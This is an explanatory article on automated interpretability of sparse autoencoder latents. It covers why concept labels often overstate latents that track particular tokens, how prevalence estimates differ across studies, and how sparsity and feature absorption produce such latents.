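# Token-tracking features with conceptual labels in automated interpretability

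## What does a feature label claim, and when does it claim too much?

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short descriptions, called labels, of the parts inside another. Typical labels are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s". Most current work labels features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the internal activity of the model being described. A single model can yield millions of features. Some respond to an idea however it is phrased. Many others respond to a particular word, spelling or piece of formatting, but their labels often name an idea anyway. The mismatch is easy to miss because a word and the idea it expresses usually appear together in ordinary text.

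### Tokens, activations and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. For example, "Pattern" with a space before it can be split into two tokens, " P" and "attern". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the numbers based on the tokens that came before. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. By the middle of the stack, the activations at the word "wait" can represent much more than the word itself, such as the kind of text it appears in or the content of the sentence so far.

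Single entries in these lists are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model can represent more properties than it has neurons when each property gets its own combination of neurons and only a few properties are present at once.

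A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo that mixing. It takes the activations $x$ at one token, expresses them through a much longer list of units, and then rebuilds $x$ from the few units that are active. Each unit is a latent, though many papers call it a feature. The encoder computes how strongly latent $i$ fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

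Here $w_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a direction that training finds for the latent, $b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder adds up one vector per latent, each in proportion to its firing:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training then lowers the average of this loss over a great many tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert w_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2$$

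The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each latent's activation and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token; $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The paper's largest SAE had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 fired on a token. A common alternative, which *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes alongside the penalty, keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

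Neither version of the loss measures meaning. It treats a latent that tracks commas the same as one that tracks sarcasm if they help reconstruction equally and are equally sparse. Training therefore produces a numbered list of latents, and someone has to work out what each one responds to.

### Where labels come from

Doing that by hand is impractical for millions of latents. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons, and later work applied their method to latents. Researchers run a large corpus through the model and record where each latent fires and how strongly. They collect its top-activating examples, the passages where it fires most strongly. Another language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short label for what they share. A scoring model then uses the label to predict where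 the latent will fire in new texts, and the score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

The version from the research group EleutherAI marks the tokens on which the latent fired. In one set of its examples, the markers surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so an explainer could reasonably conclude that the latent responds to idioms. The group estimated in July 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. At that price, researchers can easily produce far more labels than anyone will check.

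In its announcement of the method, which has the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unusual texts, because it only describes a correlation. The second warning is more relevant to overstated labels, which can have excellent scores.

### From token to concept

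*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "concept" for anything from words that start with "anti-" to legal terminology. That is sensible for a survey, but it obscures the difference between tracking a token and tracking a concept, so from here on "concept" means something that different wordings can express.

Token latents are at the lexical end and fire on one token, a small set of tokens or a short fixed phrase. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the narrowest kind, where one vocabulary item and its variants dominate the activation. One example, from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, fires on "triangle", "triangles", "Triangle" and "triangular". Its second-strongest activating token reaches only about half the activation of the strongest, and about nine in ten of its top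 entries are forms of the same word. "The word 'triangle' and its variants" would be a fair label, but "geometric shapes" would be too broad unless the latent also fired on squares.

A token-in-context latent responds to a particular token in a particular kind of text. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires most on "the" in mathematical prose, where it raises the probability of words like "denominator". It is not entirely specific to "the", since it also fires on adjectives such as "special", which likewise come before mathematical nouns. In one of their larger SAEs, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting.

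The best-known concept latent is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and the latent fired strongly on each. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. No single token could explain this. The latent also activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, argues that naming a latent after its strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because most of the time this one is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Whether a label is true therefore depends in part on how much activation counts as firing. This problem is separate from mistaking a word for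 an idea, though the same label can have both.

### A label as a prediction

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the claim behind a label an exact form. A label $E$ picks out a set of texts. The label is correct for a unit $a$ if, for every test text $q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in E$$

A feature label implies that the unit fires on all texts that fit the label and on no others. The label fails if the unit misses a text that fits or fires on one that doesn't. One GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

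Huang and colleagues tested a sample of 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 under the original method. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the texts that its label picked out (the precision), and the label picked out only 50% of the texts on which the neuron fired (the recall). A label can therefore score highly and still be quite inaccurate. These figures should not be applied to SAE latents, which are generally easier to describe than neurons.

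A label may also suggest that the model uses the unit to handle the concept. Firing alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to change the unit's value and see whether the model's output changes to match.

Some wrong labels still correctly describe a feature as tracking words. EleutherAI discusses a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but both describe words. "Encouragement to persevere" would be a different kind of error, because it replaces a phrase with something the phrase often expresses. Overly broad labels have occurred since the method began. In their contribution notes, Bills and colleagues credit the same co-author with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

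### The two-by-two test

When a latent's label names a concept but the latent may actually track a token, any test text falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the token is present and whether the concept is present.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Token present | Both readings predict firing | Token reading predicts firing, concept reading predicts silence |
| Token absent | Token reading predicts silence, concept reading predicts firing | Both readings predict silence |

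A label that names a concept is overstated if the latent fires on the token when the concept is absent, or does not fire on the concept when the token is absent.

Take an invented latent with the label "reconsidering an earlier step". Its top-activating examples come from worked solutions in mathematics, and in each the writer stops, says "wait" and corrects a mistake. The label looks right. But the latent in fact responds to the word "wait". A tester writes 100 passages for each cell and counts how many make the latent fire:

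| | Writer reconsiders a step | Writer does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" present | "Wait, I dropped the minus sign." 97 of 100 fire | "Wait for the kettle to boil." 94 of 100 fire |
| "Wait" absent | "I dropped the minus sign, so the total is wrong." 4 of 100 fire | "The kettle boils in three minutes." 1 of 100 fires |

A tester might first use only the cells where the word and the idea are both present or both absent, top left and bottom right. The concept label predicts that the feature will fire in the first cell and not in the second, which is correct for 97 + 99 = 196 of 200 passages, or 98%. The label "the word 'wait'" makes the same predictions, so it also scores 98%, and testing more passages from these two cells would not favour either label.

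The mixed cells show that the token label fits better. The concept label is correct on only 10 of their 200 passages (5%), made up of the 6 kettle passages where the latent did not fire and the 4 plain corrections where it did. The token label is correct on the other 190. Over all four cells, the concept label is correct 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 96.5% for the token label. Ordinary text rarely contains enough mixed-cell passages to tell the two labels apart, which is one reason an overstated label can score well.

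If the latent had fired in neither mixed cell, it would be a token-in-context latent that needs the word and the correction together. The label would still be overstated, because the latent would miss every correction that doesn't use the word. If it had fired in both, it would respond to either the word or the idea, and the label would leave out its response to the word. The counts would support the label as written only if the latent fired on the plain correction and not on the kettle. Real latents will often fall between these cases, and the result should then be reported as a firing rate for each mixed cell.

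Templeton and colleagues tested a real latent in much the same way. It fired on a Python function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt", and on the same slip in two other programming languages. To check whether it detected typos in general, they put "rihgt" into an English sentence about walking directions, and it did not fire. To check whether it detected only typos in code, they tried typo-free code that divided by zero or passed invalid input to a function, and it fired. The results in both mixed cells supported the label "errors in code". The researchers used a modest number of examples and do not suggest that the latent covers every kind of error, but these tests support the label far better than a list of strong activations would.

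A list of activating excerpts can fit a conceptual label without showing that the latent tracks the concept rather than particular words. Peng and colleagues print seven excerpts from congressional speeches that activate a latent labeled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", and all seven contain "action" or some form of "do". The label may well be correct, but these excerpts don't rule out that the latent is responding to those words. The examples they give for "Byzantine Empire" are stronger evidence, because they include French and Spanish passages that refer to the empire of the East without using the word "Byzantine".

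### What rides on the difference

The "wait" latent is an invented example, but Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They point out that a latent which mainly detects "wait" can separate reasoning text from other text very well and so be mistaken for a reasoning latent. Their criteria for a genuine reasoning latent include a requirement for each mixed cell. The latent must not fire on non-reasoning text that merely contains the typical phrases, and it must stay stable when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the words.

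An overstated label gives someone searching a catalogue of latents a wrong result that looks right. The error matters more when the label itself is the finding. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had specified in advance, such as what predicts whether readers click on a headline. If the latent behind such a result tracks a word, the researcher will report a finding about an idea when the evidence only concerns that word.

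Label errors matter even more in monitoring. A developer who used the invented latent to detect a model changing its mind would get false alarms on nearly all the kettle examples and would miss 96% of corrections that didn't use the word. The misses are more dangerous than the false alarms because nothing alerts the developer to them.

Steering means forcing a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error latent high on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the correct code would have produced. Both results are roughly what one would expect from the label. Forcing up a "wait" latent, however, could make the model write "wait" more often and, as Ma and colleagues caution, change its style without any reflection or backtracking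 behind it. Someone who trusted the latent's label would probably take the apparent second thoughts in the text as proof that the label was right.

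## How many latents track particular tokens?

Estimates for GPT-2 Small range from about one latent in 800 to nearly half. Both figures are for the res-jb SAEs, a family trained with one recipe and released by Joseph Bloom in 2024. The estimates differ mainly because each group of researchers defines a token latent differently, though the layer and the denominator also matter.

### Counting latents for a single word

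Cho and colleagues use the strictest definition. They take the 20 tokens that activate a latent most, as stored in the public catalogue Neuronpedia, and compute two numbers. The gap ratio compares the two highest activation values, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

It is near 0 when two tokens activate the latent about equally, and near 1 when one token is far ahead. Lexical purity is the share of the $k = 20$ entries that are forms of the same word:

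$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{k}$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th token in lowercase, without its leading space. In practice the researchers also group inflected forms, such as plurals. A latent counts as tracking a token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word, which in GPT-2 means a token that starts with a space.

Suppose a latent fires most strongly on " lantern", at 12.0, and next on " Lantern", at 7.8. Fifteen of its 20 entries are forms of "lantern", and the other five are words like "lamp". Its gap ratio is (12.0 − 7.8) / 12.0 = 0.35 and its purity is 15/20 = 0.75, so it counts. If " Lantern" had reached 11.4, the gap ratio would be 0.05 and the latent would not count, even though it would track the word "lantern" just as closely. The gap ratio can exclude a latent because it responds almost equally to two spellings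 of the same word.

Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. To get these percentages, they count latents in every layer but divide by the width of one layer's SAE. For GPT-2 Small, they count 364 latents, which is 1.48% of the 24,576 in a single layer's SAE but only about 0.12% of the 294,912 in all 12 SAEs. The table gives their GPT-2 counts at five thresholds, with both denominators.

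| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete word required? | Latents | Share of one layer's width | Share of all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The loosest threshold in the paper's main comparison gives 7,171 latents, and an appendix uses even looser thresholds. The largest single drop comes from the complete-word rule, which reduces the number of latents that pass the same gap and purity thresholds by 91%, from 4,227 to 364. That rule suits a study of words but is less suitable for judging labels, because a latent that fires only on a word fragment can also get a conceptual label. For judging labels, 4,227 is the better count.

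The number of stored tokens may also affect the count. A second export of the GPT-2 data, with only the top ten tokens per latent, gave 164 latents instead of 364 at the same thresholds. The two exports use different scales, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the shorter list.

### Does prevalence fall as models grow?

Cho and colleagues describe the fall from 1.48% to 0.14% as an effect of model size, but warn that three models cannot establish the shape of a trend. SAE width is a possible confounder. The GPT-2 SAEs have 32 latents for every number in the model's activations, compared with about seven for Gemma-2-2B and fewer than five for Gemma-2-9B. On GPT-2 alone, reducing this ratio from 32 to four cut the prevalence from 1.48% to 0.8%, so some of the apparent effect of larger models may come from their relatively narrower SAEs.

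The same paper also finds these latents with a second method, which gives different results. It compares each latent's decoder vector with every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model. The researchers compute the gap ratio from the two highest similarities instead of the two highest activations. They keep the latents in the top 1% of their layer by this ratio, provided the best match is close enough.

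By decoder vectors, token latents make up 0.62% of all latents for Gemma-2-2B, 0.55% for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% for Llama-3.1-8B. The decline between the two Gemma models almost disappears, as does most of the contrast between SAE families. Token latents are 46 times as common in the Gemma-2-9B SAEs as in the Llama ones when identified by activations, but only twice as common when identified by decoder vectors. Cho and colleagues explain that a conversion applied to the Llama SAEs after training changed their activation values, so the activation-based method found almost no token latents in them.

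However, the decoder method is more useful for locating token latents than for counting them, because it keeps only the top 1% of each layer and so cannot give a prevalence above about 1%. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, six SAEs of the same width but different designs gave between 0.92% and 0.99%. These results are so close to the limit that they would probably have agreed even if the true prevalences were far apart.

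### Feeding the model one token at a time

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, use a much looser definition. They estimate that 35% to 45% of res-jb latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These groups overlap because common pairs consist largely of common tokens, so the percentages should not be added.

Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 each token in its vocabulary on its own, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which latents fired. In layer 8, 76% of latents fired on at least one lone token. They also used n-grams to predict which tokens would activate each latent. Among the latents that fired on a lone token, the predictions matched the top token for 39% (about 30% of all latents in the layer) and at least one token for 66% (about 50% of all latents). Using the strict definition, Cho and colleagues found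 exactly one single-word latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

Hand labels help explain the difference between these results. Dooms and Wilhelm inspected the first 21 latents of the layer-8 SAE and described nine as tracking one token each, such as "told", "example" or "With". Another five responded to a small set of words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", or "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", though one of the five also depended on context. Most of the rest involved pairs of tokens. A latent for "weeks", "months" and "years" is a token latent in the sense used here, but it would probably fail on both gap ratio and purity because no single word dominates it. Even a latent for "told" would fail if it fired equally on "Told". Nine of 21 is 43%, which is within the range Dooms and Wilhelm give, though 21 latents are too few for a precise estimate.

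The lone-token test can also overcount token-tracking latents, because it shows that a token can be enough to activate a latent, but not that the latent depends on the token. A latent that responded to France in any wording or language should also fire on " France" by itself. In the two-by-two test, a lone word usually belongs in the cell where token and concept are both present, and either kind of latent should fire there. Some of the 76% may therefore be concept latents.

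The share of latents that track particular tokens could also be higher than 76%. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose might not fire on an isolated "the", so the test would miss it. Dooms and Wilhelm report that a minority of layer-8 latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and that these latents looked more semantic on inspection. They are the best candidates for latents that don't depend on local wording.

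SAE width affects this measure too. Using layer-8 SAEs of several sizes, Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many different tokens, presented alone, activated each latent strongly (above 5). The smallest SAEs had too few latents to have separate ones for individual tokens or small groups of tokens. In medium-sized SAEs, latents responded to several tokens each, and in the largest they responded to specific tokens. This fits the rise that Cho and colleagues found in wider GPT-2 SAEs. Training a wider SAE to get finer concepts will probably produce finer token latents as well.

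Training choices can also matter within one layer of one model. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents per SAE for complexity, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The res-jb latents averaged 2.5, while latents from two SAEs of standard design that they trained themselves averaged 1.7 and 1.1. The samples are too small for the exact scores to mean much, but the difference is a reason not to treat res-jb as typical.

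### Measuring concentration by degree

Any yes-or-no definition needs a cutoff, and small changes to the cutoff can move thousands of latents. An alternative is to measure how far a latent's activation is spread across different tokens. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, do this with entropy. They take the top-activating examples that the explainer reads and add up the latent's activation on each token, $A_t$. They then convert the totals to proportions and calculate:

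$$p_t = \frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

If all the activation falls on one token, the entropy is zero. A latent with 90% of its activation on " lantern" and 10% on " Lantern" has an entropy of 0.47 bits. One that spreads its activation evenly over 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits.

One latent in Heap and colleagues' sample, from layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B, has a label that describes nouns and phrases related to "economic concepts, development, and business". All three excerpts they print for it contain the words "Economic Development". The latent fires on "Development" each time, and the only other token it fires on in them is "Authority". Low entropy on such examples is a reason to doubt a broad label.

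High entropy is weaker evidence that a label is right. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding of every token with fresh random noise each time the token occurred. Tokens then had no consistent representation, so the latents could track neither tokens nor concepts, yet their entropy was consistently high. A latent can therefore have high entropy either because it responds to a concept or because its activations follow no pattern. The entropy calculation also counts different spellings of a word as different tokens, which makes some single-word latents look broader than they are. It uses only top-activating examples, so it leaves out the latent's behavior at weaker activations.

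Ma and colleagues use a larger set of texts and a related measure, the token concentration ratio. They rank tokens by the latent's mean activation on them, take the top 30, $T_{30}$, and compute the share of total activation that falls on those tokens:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{30}} A_t}{\sum_t A_t}$$

They call a latent highly token-dependent if this share exceeds 0.5. Between 30% and 78% of the latents they tested were highly token-dependent, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Each group consisted of the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, so these percentages are not estimates for SAEs in general.

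The number of token-dependent latents varied greatly with the choice of text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 30 of the 100 latents were highly token-dependent on a set of difficult mathematics problems with worked reasoning, compared with 73 of 100 on reasoning about general questions. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the researchers chose a new top 100 for each dataset. But the result is still a good reason to name the texts when reporting such a figure.

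Because the cutoff is 30 tokens, a latent that fires on only 25 different tokens in the sample has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever it responds to. Rare latents will therefore tend to look token-bound in small samples. A latent for the days of the week would have a ratio near 1 in any sample, because the concept has so few names.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a census that uses a language model instead of formulas to classify 1,000 sampled latents. The model reads ten strong activations for each latent. It assigns the latent to the surface level if one rule about form, independent of context, explains at least eight of the ten. A latent counts as a concept only if one coherent meaning best explains at least six and no surface rule is enough by itself. This method can detect a group of related words that a gap ratio would miss. But its surface rules include named entities, so even a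 clearly conceptual latent, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, might count as a surface latent.

### How the answer changes with depth

Early layers contain the most token latents by almost every measure. Cho and colleagues counted 364 token latents in GPT-2 Small, of which 331 are in layer 0 and 17 are in layer 1. No later layer has more than four. In early layers, the model has combined little information across positions, so the activations at a word mostly represent the word itself.

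Dooms and Wilhelm found a similar change by shortening texts. They took the passage on which a latent fired most strongly and ran only its last token, then its last two, and so on until the latent fired. In layer 5 of GPT-2, a few tokens were always enough, but some latents in layer 10 needed more.

Heap and colleagues found that entropy rises with depth in trained Pythia models. In copies with random weights, entropy was usually lower and did not show the same rise. The broader latents in later layers therefore depend on what those layers learned in training, not only on activations passing through more layers.

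The results disagree about what happens near the end of the model. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues found the lowest concentration and the highest entropy in the middle layers, with latents becoming more token-bound again towards the output. They report similar trends in other models. The decoder-based counts of Cho and colleagues show a similar dip in two Gemma models:

| Model | Early peak | Lowest count | Last layer |
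|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 157 (layer 2) | 51 (layer 19) | 101 (layer 25) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 157 (layer 4) | 42 (layers 25 and 26) | 141 (layer 41) |

The low points are well past the halfway mark, so "middle" is only approximate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the count does not recover, falling from 328 latents in layer 1 to one in the last layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the count peaked at layer 6 instead of layer 2 for an SAE family with a different training recipe. The shift away from tokens after the first layers is fairly well supported, but the return to them at the end may depend on the model and the SAE.

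Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to early layers mostly processing words and late layers increasingly preparing the next token. Two other studies of Gemma models fit this account. In one, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) examined latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10. Some in the middle layers appeared to track a passage's current topic, and some in the last layers promoted tokens that begin with a particular letter. Latents that fire this often are unusual, so other latents may not follow the same sequence.

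*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that a different group, latents that fired for only one noun in the study's dataset, grew in Gemma-3-4B from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24 and then levelled off. The paper interprets this as the model starting to choose its next word, but also notes that some of these latents may have fired at random.

Next-word prediction can explain a late rise in concentration only if late layers contain many latents that promote a next word closely tied to the current word, which the concentration results do not establish. The ratio depends on the tokens where a latent fires. A latent that promotes "to" after "due" would have a high ratio because the next word depends so closely on the current one. But a latent that promotes "Street" fires before "Street" appears, perhaps on many different street names, so it would have a low ratio even though it is tied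 to one output token.

A layer's average also doesn't show where token information is most useful for a given prediction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a method that selects, for each token, the layer whose state matters most for predicting the next token. For features that track tokens and syntax, the selected layers were spread across the model. The deepest of three bands, layers 9 to 11, had the largest share at 40.1%. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a late-layer latent is conceptual because of its depth, even though most single-word latents are in early layers.

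### Stating a prevalence figure

To be defensible, a figure should come with the model, the layer, the SAE family and width, the threshold, the denominator and, if the measure depends on activations, the texts used. For example, in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 24,576 latents in the res-jb SAE (1.35%) have a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a complete word as their top token, based on the 20 top-activating tokens stored in Neuronpedia. For layer 8 of the same model, one could report that 76% of res-jb latents fire on at least one token presented alone. Both statements can be true, but neither supports a general claim about the share of SAE latents that are token latents.

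## Why do sparse autoencoders learn token latents, and can training change that?

SAEs probably learn many token latents because of the makeup of the training text, the sparsity penalty, and a tendency for latents tied to specific words to absorb more general properties. The loss does not reward meaning or explicitly reward tracking words. Several groups have changed SAE training to get more conceptual latents. Their methods change what latents respond to, though some of the reported gains depend on how the researchers measured them.

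### Short sequences dominate the training data

An activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so a given token always produces the same activation when it comes first in a text. The number of possible activations grows exponentially further into the text, and most of them are very rare. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that this leaves an SAE's training data badly unbalanced. In OpenWebText, a public web corpus, they found many short sequences that were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence.

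This matters more because an activation in context often still resembles the one its token produces alone. Dooms and Wilhelm ran about 38,000 prompts through several models and compared the activation at the last token with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The activation from the last token alone was often nearly the closest match in the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full prompt's activation adequately, even in deeper layers.

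An SAE that minimizes its average error will reconstruct the most frequent activations best, and these come from common tokens and short phrases. This is consistent with the res-jb SAEs, where reconstruction error in layers 5, 8 and 11 falls as a token becomes more frequent, and the most common sequences also activate fewer latents. Dooms and Wilhelm interpret this as memorization and suggest that the most common tokens get their own latents, while less common tokens share a latent with others of similar meaning. These shared latents are easy to mislabel because a handful of related words looks much like a concept.

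The frequency account is still a hypothesis. Common tokens also appeared more often in the language model's own training data, so their activations may be easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to the SAE's training data. Training an SAE on text with more even token frequencies would help separate the two explanations.

### The sparsity penalty favors a fixed cue over varied meaning

The sparsity penalty can favor a word over a meaning even when the two always occur together. Ma and colleagues show this with a simplified model of the activations in reasoning text:

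$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with strength $a$ along a single direction $v_1$. The second part, $g$, stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and how the writer divides the steps. It spans $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to the cue and to one another. Its coordinates are independent random draws with mean zero and variance $1/(k-1)$, so the energy (squared length) of this part averages $b^2$ however many directions there are.

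The SAE's task in this model is to find the code $z$ that minimizes

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$. The dictionary already contains every direction it needs, so without the penalty the reconstruction would be perfect. Any loss comes from the penalty alone.

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve the problem one direction at a time. If $h$ has the coordinate $x$ along some direction, the best code moves $x$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if $x$ is already within $\lambda/2$ of zero. A large coordinate therefore loses only a small fraction of its size.

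Suppose $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The cue and the varied part then have equal energy on average, and each coordinate shrinks by up to 0.1. The cue drops from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps $0.9^2$, or 81%, of its energy. If the varied part covers 100 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.1, and most coordinates go to zero. If it covers 900 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.033, so a coordinate must be more than three times the typical size to stay nonzero.

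The theorem puts an upper bound on how much energy the code recovers from the varied part:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cutoff $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size of a coordinate. The table gives the bound and the exact expected value for the example.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Bound on energy kept | Exact expected energy kept |
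|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue keeps 81% in every row. The bound is loose, so the actual loss is more severe than it suggests.

SAEs that keep the $K$ largest activations have a milder version of the same problem. The cue is almost certain to be among the $K$ largest if it is much bigger than a typical coordinate, and it then keeps its full strength. The share of the varied part's energy that survives is at most

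$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln\left(2(k-1)\right) + 2\right)$$

With $K = 20$, this comes to about 38% for 900 directions and 13% for 3,000. Keeping the share constant would require $K$ to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions.

Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, and it makes three strong simplifications. First, it assumes an orthonormal dictionary, whose directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A real SAE has far more latents than dimensions, so it could give a common combination of directions its own latent. Second, the model assumes isotropic variation, with the same average energy in every direction. Real reasoning is probably more uneven. For example, noticing an arithmetic slip may be common enough to get its own latent. Third, the theorem covers only decoding, the search for the best code with a fixed dictionary.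 A real SAE learns its dictionary and computes each code in a single encoder pass.

The most important assumption for labels is that the varied part averages to zero, which means the cue is the only thing all the reasoning texts have in common. If a language model had one stable direction for "reconsidering an earlier step", the SAE could keep that direction at the same penalty as the cue. The Golden Gate Bridge latent suggests that some concepts have such a direction. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could learn a word instead of a meaning that has no direction of its own, but only experiments can show which meanings lack one.

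### Latents for specific words can absorb general properties

Sparsity can also cause a latent that otherwise looks general to fail to fire in some cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their main example is a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", which has its own latent.

Training can lead to this arrangement because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation at "short" is $p + c$. If each property has its own latent, both latents fire at strength 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead has $p + c$ as its decoder vector, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs the activation by itself and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

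For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must not fire on "short". An encoder direction of $p - c$ does this by giving 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Reconstruction is perfect whether or not the latent fires on "short", and the sparsity penalty for other S words is the same, so the loss is lower when the latent doesn't fire on "short" because the penalty on that word is smaller.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one feature (the specific one) occur only when another (the general one) was present. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's decoder vector became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were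 unaffected.

In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers checked that the "short" latent had taken on spelling information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations, and compared its direction with each latent's decoder vector. The "short" latent's decoder vector was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing it had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". That effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

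Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where one absorbing latent dominates and the main latents don't fire at all. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has already moved the spelling information to a later position.

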